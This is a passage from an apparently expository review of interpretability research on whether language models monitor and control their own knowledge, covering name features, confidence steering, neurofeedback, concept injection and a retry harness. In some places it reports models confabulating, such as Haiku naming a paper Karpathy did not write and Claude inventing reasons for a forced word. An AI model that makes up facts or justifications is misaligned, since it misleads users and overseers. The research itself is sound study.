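Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. They then tested the features in the chat versions, which Google had trained further to decline some questions. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2B model decline almost every time, for every kind of name. Strengthening the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name pattern, it declined far less often. For comparison, they also strengthened ten randomly chosen features. The 9B model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

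The pushes were about twice the size of the activations. In the two-number example, this would be like adding a push of size 10 to activations of size 5. Such a large push shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does at its normal strength. Altering the weights gives better evidence of the feature's normal role because it adds nothing to the activations.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how these features affect recall. When Gemma answers a question about a name, early layers gather information about the name at its last token. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, then fetch the relevant fact. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could normally answer questions about it, and strengthening the known-name feature made them attend more. The unknown-name feature therefore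 changes how the model retrieves the answer, as well as making an apology more likely.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of Haiku in which 30 million features replace some of its components, and used the copy to trace which features strengthen or suppress others on a given prompt. They then checked their hypotheses by changing features in Haiku itself.

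When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. The tracing suggests this sequence:

1. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Haiku's default is to decline.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, as with Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
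4. With the default suppressed, features for Jordan and for sports produce "basketball".

Without the conversation format, Haiku simply completes the sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

The same mechanism can produce a false answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several features that respond to Jordan's name were also weakly active on Karpathy's. They apparently suppressed the default to decline even though Haiku couldn't recall a paper of his, and it then guessed a plausible one. Haiku declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors.

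| Question | Usual response | Intervention | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Activate "unknown name" | Does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
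| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Strongly suppress "known answer" and related features | Declines |

The third intervention should have worked if the account were complete. Lindsey and colleagues also needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They studied individual prompts, so their results don't show how often the mechanism determines whether Haiku answers. Across all the behaviours in the paper, from writing poems to medical diagnosis, they report that the tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases reveal only a small fraction of what the model does.

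### Steering confidence

A model can also be unsure about a familiar name. Kumaran and colleagues only measured confidence in their tests of declining in GPT-4o, but they changed it directly in Gemma 3 27B. The questions again had a fifth option for declining. For questions that Gemma had answered correctly, the researchers compared the probability of its answer with the probability of declining. They averaged the activations on 25 questions with a wide margin between the two, subtracted the average on 25 with a narrow margin, and used the difference as the direction for high confidence.

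They then steered the model along this direction on 500 other questions, changing the activations by at most 6 per cent of their size, far less than in the experiments on names. Gemma declined 28.2 per cent of the questions without steering, 66.5 per cent when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

Steering mostly changed how willing the model was to answer, and did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, 59.2 per cent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 53.7 per cent under the strongest steering towards high confidence. If steering left the answers unchanged, about 51 per cent of the additional answers the model gave at high confidence were right, so the answers it withheld at low confidence were only slightly worse than those it gave.

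Kumaran and colleagues considered three other explanations for a model declining to answer: the question's difficulty, how easily a search of Wikipedia finds relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. In GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these. This comparison is statistical and comes from a different model than the steering result, but the effect of steering in Gemma also held after correcting for difficulty.

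The researchers defined the direction partly by the probability of declining, so steering may simply have made the fifth option more or less likely, without changing any estimate of whether an answer was right. This possibility is harder to exclude. In their statistical analysis, a shift of probability between the fifth option and the real answers accounts for 67 per cent of the effect, and a change in how readily the model declines at a given confidence accounts for 26 per cent. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a shift of probability towards the fifth option is almost the same as the decision to decline. The 67 per cent therefore doesn't show that a separate estimate of confidence caused the decision.

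*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) largely avoids this problem by deriving the directions before the prompt mentions declining. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence in words. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found one direction for the stated confidence and another for the probability of the chosen answer. He removed from the confidence direction the part it shared with the probability direction, then steered with the remainder while the model was making the later decision. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma decline more often, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely declined anyway. Steering with the probability direction, after removing the shared part, also changed the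 decision.

This is better evidence that something connected with confidence affects declining, but Kumaran doubts that stated confidence is mainly an estimate of being right. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted the later decision whether to answer or decline better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in the area under the curve. The probability of the answer showed no reliable difference between the two. In Gemma 4, a probe of the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an area of 0.94, while a similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

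Kumaran infers that the model is largely ready to commit or decline once it has answered. At the end of the question, the area under the curve for predicting the later decision was only 0.68. But the model had not yet seen the list of options at that point, so reading them may account for some of the rise to 0.94. Kumaran also recorded these activations while the model was rereading its answer in a new prompt, so they may reflect the answer's text rather than the process that produced it.

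A confidence signal that tracks decisions better than it tracks correctness could still be metacognitive, because people can show the same pattern, as the students tested by Koriat and Goldsmith did on deceptive questions. Kumaran was also the lead author of the earlier study, and both steering experiments used Google models and trivia from the same source. Replication by another group would therefore strengthen the evidence.

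### Applying the six conditions

| Condition | Name features in Gemma 2 and Haiku | Confidence before the answer in Gemma 3 | State after the answer in Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Disputed | Disputed: declining competes with the answers in one choice | More plausible: a later step judges an earlier answer |
| Monitoring | Of the name, yes; of recall, unproven | Plausible | Plausible, but the model rereads its answer as text |
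| Control | Supported by intervention | Supported, with doubt about what the direction represents | Supported for the decision to show the answer |
| Asymmetry | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Self-model that monitoring updates | At most a judgment that the name is known | Possibly an estimate of confidence; updating not shown | Possibly a readiness to commit; updating not shown |
| Both levels working at the same time | Met if there are two levels | Met if there are two levels | Not met: the answer is already complete |

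The evidence for control is better than in most experiments on people, because the researchers changed a quantity inside the system and its behaviour changed as a result. It is harder to settle whether the name features form a meta level, partly because researchers define metacognition differently. Liu and colleagues mention a definition by Li and others, who describe it as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. The name features arguably meet that definition, but Nelson and Narens require more.

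### The case for a meta level

The framework defines levels by their relation to each other, so features can count as meta-level without occupying a separate region of the model. Ferrando and colleagues selected their features by whether the particular model they studied could recall facts about a name, so the features carry information about that model's own success at recall. The unknown-name feature also changes the attention heads that retrieve those facts, so if retrieval is the object level, the feature regulates it as it happens.

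People seem to use a similar mechanism. On Koriat's account, the student's feeling of knowing, which determines whether she searches her memory, also comes from cues. If a quick, fallible judgment counts as monitoring in the student, it seems arbitrary to call a similar judgment in a network a reflex. Haiku's mistake about Karpathy would then be a misleading feeling of knowing, which the framework allows.

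### The case for a reflex

The name features may respond to familiar names without representing the process of recall, just as the blink reflex protects the eye from an approaching object without any model of seeing. The names a model has facts about are usually famous, so a feature for fame would also have passed Ferrando and colleagues' selection. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of its knowledge or only guesses from the name what it is likely to know.

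Suppression alone doesn't establish asymmetry either. In Haiku, the features for Michael Jordan activate both "basketball" and the "known answer" features, so the process that recognises him also produces the supposed judgment about the answer, which then suppresses a competing response. Features throughout a network suppress one another, and if that were enough for control in Nelson and Narens's sense, nearly every feature would be a meta level for some other feature. To defend calling the "known answer" features a meta level, someone would have to show that they model and control recall and that recall does not model or control them in return, which nobody has yet done.

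The self-model is the most serious difficulty. When the student searches for *hirondelle* and nothing comes, her feeling of knowing falls until she gives up. The name features in Gemma 2 2B probably can't respond to a failed search in this way. Information in this kind of network moves only from earlier to later layers until the model writes a token. Features that separate known from unknown names work best from about layer 9, while two of the important attention heads that retrieve facts are in layers 18 and 20. A feature in an earlier layer can therefore change what those heads do but can't receive their results before the answer begins, so it has control over the search without feedback from it, like the garden sprinkler on a timer.

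Someone who wants to call the feature a monitor could count recognising a name and fetching a fact as two stages of one object-level process. The feature would then monitor the first stage and control the second, much as md_2 in the evolved network reads a stored pattern and stops the network from answering. This makes the claim of monitoring easier to defend, but the feature's estimate still wouldn't change when the model failed to fetch the fact.

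Features in later layers could receive the result of the search. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that may do this in an earlier small Gemma chat model. Its activation before the model answered predicted errors with an area under the curve of 0.73. But the feature is also active on news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general rather than what the model itself doesn't know.

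The evidence currently favours treating the name features as a reflex, because they have shown control but not the updating that the fifth condition requires. An experiment could test whether later features meet that condition. Researchers would leave the recognition of a name intact, block the heads that fetch facts about it, and measure the features that promote declining. If those features became stronger when recall failed, and random interference of the same size did not have this effect, they would be responding to recall as well as to the name. If they stayed the same while the model guessed, that would support the reflex interpretation.

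## Language models' access to their own activations

In the experiments on names and confidence, researchers changed a model's activations and observed whether it declined to answer. Similar techniques can test whether a model has any access to its own activations. Researchers choose an internal state they can measure or create, then ask the model to report or change it.

### Teaching a model to label its activations

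In neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience, a computer turns a person's brain activity into a score and displays it, for example as a circle that grows and shrinks. The person tries to raise the score without knowing how the computer calculates it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) adapted the technique to language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*.

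1. They gave a model short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour, recorded its activations at one layer and averaged them over each sentence.
2. They chose a direction in the activations. One was the direction that best separated moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these have no clear meaning.
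3. They measured how far each sentence lay along the chosen direction. If its average activations were (3, 4) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), its position would be 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.
4. They labelled the sentence 1 if its position was above the median and 0 if it was below.
5. They put up to 256 labelled sentences in a prompt, which described the label as a score of "the activation of your brain", and had the model predict the label of a new sentence.

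Llama 3.1 8B's predictions improved with more examples. For the moral direction, they improved quickly and then levelled off. They were worse for the principal components, and worst for those along which the model's activations varied least. A simple classifier with access to all the activations did much better than the model, so Ji-An and colleagues concluded that a model can report only a small part of its internal activity.

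### A label without a self-model

Ji-An and colleagues hold that a model must monitor its activations to predict the labels, because the activations define them. But the model computes those activations from the sentence, so the label is also a fact about the sentence. Someone who saw only the prompt could work out that sentences about kind acts are labelled 1 and those about cruel acts 0. The model uses its activations to do the same, but it uses them for everything it does. It can identify a sentence as French, for example, without representing anything about its activations.

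In the paper's sense, a model monitors a direction if it can learn to output a label that matches the position of its activations along that direction. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, so this usage is legitimate. It requires much less than the fifth condition, because the model only has to learn a rule for one direction from examples in the prompt. The model needs no estimate of where its activations lie before the first example, and it keeps neither the rule nor any estimate after the prompt ends.

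The rule is a way of sorting sentences, though a defender could call it a temporary self-model because each new example updates it. Similarly, a student might see her old essays marked 1 or 0 according to a brain scan taken while she wrote them. She might notice that the essays about her family all got a 1 and correctly predict the mark for the next one. She would have learned something that correlates with her brain activity, without having any estimate of how her writing was going.

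Changing the activations while keeping the sentence the same gives better evidence. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used neurofeedback labels for a model's belief states, then intervened on those states and found that the model's reports changed too. This shows that the reports depend on the activations, but not that the model represents them as its own state, because a changed activation may just make the model read the sentence differently.

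### Shifting the activations

To test control, Ji-An and colleagues told the model to imitate one of the two labels. In the explicit version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could only change how it processed that sentence. They swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 in half the prompts, in case the digits themselves had an effect.

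They measured control by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average positions under the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 5.5 and 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2, *d* is 0.5. With bell-shaped distributions, a randomly chosen sentence written under the first instruction would score higher than one written under the second about 64 per cent of the time.

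Control grew with the number of examples, was strongest for the moral direction, and was generally stronger in larger models and deeper layers. It was much weaker in the implicit version, so most of the explicit effect came from the model's choice of words.

The models' control over their activations was also imprecise. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the intended direction by the average effect on the others. The ratio was above 1 for the first 32 principal components but below 1 for components 128 and 512, where the instruction moved other directions more, on average, than the intended one. Even an early component usually moved more in response to prompts aimed at other directions than to prompts aimed at it.

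The implicit version doesn't fully rule out ordinary text-writing either. A model that has seen the examples may prepare to write a moral sentence, and that preparation may still show in its activations when it reads the sentence the researchers supplied. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) therefore removed the examples in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a score between 0 and 100, without knowing that it came from a classifier for sentiment, morality or truth. High scores went to one end of the classifier's scale in some sessions and to the opposite end in others. In the remaining sessions, the score was random.

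Of 120 comparisons between the two ends, 45 were significant in the right direction. Half of the comparisons concerned the activations and half the model's own verdict on the sentence. All the effects were small, with *d* or its equivalent below 0.5, and they varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B produced 19 significant results out of 30, but the larger Qwen3-32B only 6. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models have no reliable control. That seems right, although 45 is too many to be due to chance. Over half (24) came from the sentiment sentences, where a run of high scores, like praise, might by itself make the model's activations more positive.

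Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, dealt with that problem by telling the model to raise a score in some sessions and to lower the same score in others. They compared each session with one that displayed random scores. They used 42 different scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. On their scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences.

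In the first experiment, the models wrote freely for 20 turns. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But equally skilled writers moved the scores just as far when the scores came from another model's activations. No model did significantly better with its own activations than expected from its general writing skill. The writers had apparently learned from the scores which sentences worked.

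The second experiment kept the sentence fixed. After 30 turns, the two instructions had moved scores apart by 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. In the other seven models, the gap stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The three larger effects are statistically significant, although random scores may not be a perfect comparison. Baldelli and colleagues don't know what causes these effects.

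A few models can shift their activations slightly without changing the text. This is some evidence for the third condition, but the experimenters supply the monitoring by giving the model information about its activations as a number in the prompt.

### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey created internal states instead of measuring existing ones. He asked nine Claude models about each of 50 words, recorded their activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He used the difference as the pattern for that concept. He then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into its activations, added a pattern at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

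A trial counted as a success only if the model named the right concept and reported detecting something before it mentioned that concept. The order matters because a model that keeps talking about the sea could infer from its own output that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 performed similarly, and the other models generally did worse. Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing when injections were weak, and its answers became incoherent or garbled when they were very strong. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

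None of the nine models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms, as did the base models. No base model's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell what it had been about to say. He forced an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually apologised and called the word an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say the word, and made up a reason. Adding the pattern afterwards did not have this effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. This arguably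 fits the second condition better than noticing a planted concept does, because checking a word against what the model was about to say could be useful in ordinary conversation.

### Noticing, or just answering yes

Lindsey tested whether an injection makes a model more likely to answer yes to any question. He injected the same patterns before unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. An injection might instead make the model more likely to talk about the ocean, and the model might claim to detect a thought because that gives it a way to do so. He therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

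Other groups have found the effect in open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a test by Godet in which the model did better than chance on a task that did not require a yes-or-no answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an injection changed the probabilities of an open model's possible answers even when the model went on to deny noticing anything, so counting answers alone may underestimate how often models detect injections.

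It is harder to tell whether the model detects the injection or infers it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes work by Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated the experiment in open models to test an explanation they call probability matching. If "ocean" is strongly active, the model predicts text about the sea, so an ordinary prompt about injected thoughts may seem out of place. The model might then infer from this mismatch that something has happened to it. According to *Latent Introspection*, another group found that models which detect injections can't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text, which suggests that the models are detecting anomalies in general.

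Such an alarm could still meet the second condition. If the text is the same and only the activations differ, a difference in the signal must carry information about the processing, even if the model attributes it to the wrong source. Nelson and Narens allowed for such distorted reports. But the alarm would support only a very thin self-model, such as "something is unusual", and might only be a response to surprising text. Lindsey doubts that one baseline for normal activity would be enough, since what is normal depends on the prompt. He also acknowledges that he has not directly shown that the model internally represents its own state, as opposed to the ocean.

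Training greatly improves the reports. In work by Rivera and Africa, a small amount of further training let models detect injections with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and name 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites this as support for its finding that models have more introspective ability than they show by default. The training may equally have created some of that ability, but in either case the network contained information that a report could use.

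### Thinking about aquariums

To test intentional control, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched the pattern for that word. In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. When the prompt only mentioned the word in a positive or negative statement, such as that aquariums do or do not exist, the difference was much smaller or absent.

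In most models, the word stayed somewhat active even when the model was told not to think about it. In Opus 4.1, this activity faded by the final layer, so it was unlikely to affect what the model wrote.

Here an instruction controls the activations, and this may not involve any monitoring. Lindsey suggests that the network marks the word as worth attending to, as it would if someone had asked it to write about aquariums. The older and weaker models generally showed a larger difference between the two instructions, whereas the newest ones were best at detecting injections. This pattern is hard to explain if detection and control are parts of one loop. In a better test, researchers could inject a concept, ask the model to suppress anything it detects, and check whether it suppresses the concept only on the trials where it reports one.

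### A workspace of words the model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the activations that a model can put into words. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain processes most information in separate systems and makes a small part of it available to all of them at once. People can report that part and reason with it.

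Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later. For layer ℓ it uses the average

J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

where h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at token *t*, h(final, t′) for those in the last layer at the same or a later token, and E for the average over tokens and a thousand prompts. If strengthening a pattern raises the score of "France" by 3 in one prompt and by 0 in two others, its average effect is 1. Averaging picks out patterns that generally make a word easier to say. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a small number of these patterns.

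Gurnee and colleagues report that a model can also call up the contents of the J-space on request, reason with them and apply them to different tasks. Once "France" is active there, for instance, the model can retrieve the country's capital or currency. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude's use of the J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities.

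Most of these contents belong to the object level. "France" is about a country, and a bug that the model has noticed in some code is about the code. Making such contents available for report doesn't turn them into information about the model's own processing, just as a student who can say "swallow" is not thereby judging her memory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as a "reportable subframe", which fits this reading. (A frame here is a set of patterns from which one can build the activations.)

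Some contents of the J-space come closer to monitoring. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared there, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. "BUT" appeared after researchers forced a model to begin a reply against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when the model failed to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues describe such cases as traces of self-monitoring by the Assistant, the character a chat model plays.

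"Halfway" could describe the list of numbers on the page. "BUT" may only be preparation for the next sentence, since the lens finds words the model is disposed to say. "Damn" is the most interesting because it seems to mark an internal failure. One could test for monitoring by strengthening the forbidden thought without changing the text and checking whether "damn" became stronger. If removing "damn" then made the model worse at suppressing the thought, that would also be evidence of control.

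### Asymmetry inside a network

| Condition | Neurofeedback | Concept injection | J-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Not shown: reading the sentence may be enough | Plausible: noticing takes a step beyond the concept | Not shown by availability for report |
| Monitoring | Hard to separate from reading the sentence | Supported, though unreliable and perhaps only of anomalies | Suggestive traces |
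| Control | Tiny effects in a few models, using an outside score | Shown separately, by instruction | Contents affect reasoning, but most are not about the process |
| Asymmetry | Not tested | Not tested | Doubtful for the J-space as a whole |
| Self-model that monitoring updates | A temporary rule for sorting sentences | At most a sense that something is unusual | Possible, for progress on a task |
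| Both levels working at the same time | Possible when shifting activations | Met if there are two levels | Met if there are two levels |

Asymmetry has the least evidence, partly because the architecture makes it look easy to establish. A judgment that forms two-thirds of the way through the layers can draw on earlier layers but can't affect them until the model writes a token and reads it back. This one-way flow of information lets the judgment monitor the earlier layers, like Nelson and Narens's spy, but a meta level must also control the object level.

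Baldelli and colleagues cite a strict definition of introspection by Singh and others. It requires a report to depend on internal states beyond what is in the text, and to come from second-order representations, which represent the states that do the task. A report that met this definition would be evidence for two levels and for monitoring, but a researcher would still have to compare the two directions of influence between the levels.

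Suppose one set of components recalls a fact and another judges whether recall has worked. Blocking recall should lower the judgment. Lowering the judgment while leaving recall intact should make the model search again, perhaps at the next token, or give up. The researcher would then check whether the recall components also represent the judgment and use that representation to correct it. The recall components should carry some trace of the judgment, since control has to reach them. A heater's state also depends on its thermostat, but the heater has no model of the thermostat. The two sets of components would be like the department chairmen, with neither of them the meta level, only if the recall components also modelled and adjusted the judgment.

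The J-space as a whole is a poor candidate for the meta level in such a test. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a format that many parts of the network read from and write to, so it is more like a noticeboard than a supervisor. Any asymmetry would have to be between the components that use it, for example if one wrote "damn" to the J-space and another responded by suppressing the thought.

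## Metacognition supplied by prompts and external controllers

Researchers who can't find a meta level inside a language model can build one around it. A program asks the model how confident it is and uses the reply to decide what the model does next. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, based such a program on the Nelson–Narens framework and called it a metacognitive harness. (A harness is the software that sends a model its prompts and handles its outputs.)

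### How the harness works

The harness runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any further training. For each question it follows these steps:

1. Sonnet reads the question and rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer. The prompt forbids it to calculate anything.
2. Sonnet solves the problem. In the same output, it rates its confidence that the answer is right and gives a reason.
3. A support vector machine, a simple method for drawing a boundary between two groups of points, takes the two ratings and decides whether to accept the answer. Cao and colleagues had fitted it on 100 separate problems, using Sonnet's ratings and whether each of its answers was right.
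4. If the rule rejects the answer, Sonnet tries again, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working, and the prompt tells it to use a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a new call to a model reads the working and answers in random order, without the ratings, and must pick one.

One question asked in which present-day Vietnamese province the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Sonnet rated itself at 0.30 before trying and at 0.18 after its first answer, Nghe An. The rule required more attempts, and Sonnet answered Nam Dinh, Ninh Binh and Thai Binh. The last call chose Nam Dinh, which was correct. On an easy programming task, Sonnet also started at 0.30 but rated its finished program at 0.99, so the rule stopped it after one attempt.

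### What the harness gained

Cao and colleagues tested the harness on 1,859 questions: 668 on expert-level science and other subjects, 388 programming tasks and 803 problems about images. They compared it with other ways of using more computation with the same model.

| Method | Right answers | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Prompting the model to keep reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
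| Having the model criticise and revise its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, with a scoring model choosing | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, with a language model deciding | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness did best and cost just over half as much as the runner-up. It got about 60 more questions right than the runner-up, and about 37 of those were about images.

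These comparisons don't show that the ratings caused the gain, because the harness also gives each new attempt feedback on the earlier ones and chooses the final answer in its own way. To separate these effects, Cao and colleagues ran variants on 100 of the test questions. Sonnet got 44 per cent right with one attempt and 47 per cent with the full harness. When the harness retried at random instead of using the ratings, with the same average number of attempts, it got 45.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the full harness runs from 37 to 57, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Cao and colleagues still conclude that the gain comes from directing the retries, not just from making more of them.

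The ratings did help the harness decide when to stop. When it accepted the first answer, that answer was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.6 per cent when it stopped at random. That advantage may have added little accuracy because retrying could correct few of the other answers, since four attempts produced a right answer to only 53 of the 100 questions. A random-retry test on all 1,859 questions would give better evidence.

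In the main results, accuracy improved mainly on questions where Sonnet had been unsure. It rose from 16 to 42 per cent on questions with low ratings after the first attempt and from 36 to 55 per cent on those with medium ratings, but fell from 67 to 64 per cent on those with high ratings. However, any method of retrying can improve accuracy more on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

### Confidence and effort in nine models

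Cao and colleagues built the harness because they believed that models don't act on their own confidence. They had nine models rate their confidence on the 100 fitting problems, before and after answering, and grouped each model's problems by low, medium and high ratings. Accuracy mostly rose with the ratings, but the length of reasoning followed no common pattern across models. Anthropic's models often reasoned for less time when they were more confident, while several open-weight models reasoned for longer.

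The paper's title claims more than this. A model that saves its effort for harder questions would be expected to reason more briefly when its confidence is high, but shorter reasoning doesn't prove control. Hard questions may simply take more steps, just as hard words take students longer to learn. Confidence could also affect things other than length. In the experiments by Kumaran, Daw and others, GPT-4o's confidence predicted which questions it would decline.

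It is also doubtful that low confidence should always lead to more effort. In Nelson and Narens's account of retrieval, a weak feeling of knowing is a reason to give up and leave a blank, as the student does in the examination. The harness instead makes more attempts on questions with a low initial rating. It can't leave a blank, so it would gain nothing by giving up.

Cao and colleagues also tried a rule closer to the 1990 account. It multiplied the rating before the attempt by the remaining doubt after it, so that the harness would retry problems that had looked solvable but weren't solved. If Sonnet rated its answer at 0.3, an initial rating of 0.8 would give 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and an initial rating of 0.1 would give 0.07. Accuracy on the 100 questions was 42 per cent with this rule, five points lower than with the fitted rule, but the intervals again overlap widely.

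### What is inside the loop and what is outside the model

| Condition | The harness as a whole |
|---|---|
| Two levels | Met by design: one part solves, another decides whether to accept |
| Monitoring | Present in form, but the ratings may mostly describe the question |
| Control | Met: the rule stops the solving or starts it again |
| Asymmetry | Met by design: the rule judges and controls the solver, which has no model of the rule |
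| Self-model that monitoring updates | Met at the minimum: a rating of the latest answer |
| Both levels working at the same time | Not met within an attempt, since the rule acts only between attempts |

Control is easier to establish here than in any of the experiments on language models alone, because someone wrote the program that turns ratings into retries, so we know that the ratings cause the retries. But the harness exercises this control. If a student rates each of her answers and a tutor decides which ones she must redo, the two together have both monitoring and control, but the student herself has shown only that she can produce useful ratings.

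That doesn't disqualify the harness, because the framework doesn't require the two levels to be in the same place, and programmers also designed the meta level of the symbolic program MIDCA. But it does limit what Cao and colleagues can conclude about Sonnet. They suggest that strong models may already have useful metacognitive ability but need a harness to act on it. Without the harness, such a model would only be like Nelson and Narens's spy.

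It is less clear whether the ratings are monitoring at all. Sonnet gives each rating after its working, in the same output, so the rating could draw on how the attempt went. But Sonnet gave nearly the same rating to every attempt at a given problem. The typical standard deviation was 0.048 within a problem, compared with 0.270 across problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest rating scored 44 per cent on the 100-question test, no better than making a single attempt. Cao and colleagues therefore hide the ratings from the final call. The ratings may be similar partly because each retry's input includes the earlier ones, but the simplest explanation is that they mainly reflect how hard the problem looks.

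The self-model is correspondingly simple. Cao and colleagues describe Nelson and Narens's meta level as maintaining a model of the object level, but their decision rule receives only two numbers. One stays fixed after the first step, and each attempt replaces the other. The rule can't detect that three attempts have brought no progress, whereas the student learning *hirondelle* changed her method because she had an estimate of how fast she was learning. The harness keeps a history of answers, ratings and reasons, but gives it to the solver, not the rule.

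The harness also resembles the examiner in Nelson and Narens's 1994 chapter, who marks a finished essay and sends it back. If the whole series of attempts counts as a single process, the rule intervenes before the process ends, but it still can't interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

Cao and colleagues describe their work as "an operational translation" of the principle that monitoring is useful only when coupled to control, and not as a literal model of human memory. That description is fair, so it is no objection that Sonnet doesn't retrieve facts as people do. But the description doesn't justify calling the second rating a "judgment of learning". A judgment of learning predicts performance on a later test. Sonnet gives its rating after it has answered, with no later test to come, so in Nelson and Narens's terms the rating is retrospective confidence.

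The label matters when comparing machines with people. For example, students' failure to allow for the delay before a test has no counterpart when a machine rates an answer it has already given. Cao and colleagues use "feeling of knowing" in a sense closer to the original, since Nelson and Narens allowed for a quick feeling before a memory search begins.

### A fuller translation without an experiment

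Oh and Gobet rewrote the framework as an algorithm for language models, called Monitor-Generate-Verify. It separates judgments of learning, which belong to study, from confidence, which belongs to retrieval. It also keeps the framework's two levels, the asymmetry between them, and the point that monitoring and control are logically independent.

Their study algorithm divides time between items in inverse proportion to the learner's sense of mastery. If a learner has 70 minutes for three items rated 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the inverses are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, so the items get 40, 20 and 10 minutes. An item leaves the list once its judgment of learning reaches the norm of study. The inverse rule reproduces a weakness of the older theory. If the first item were rated 0.01, it would take about 67 of the 70 minutes, even if it were unlearnable.

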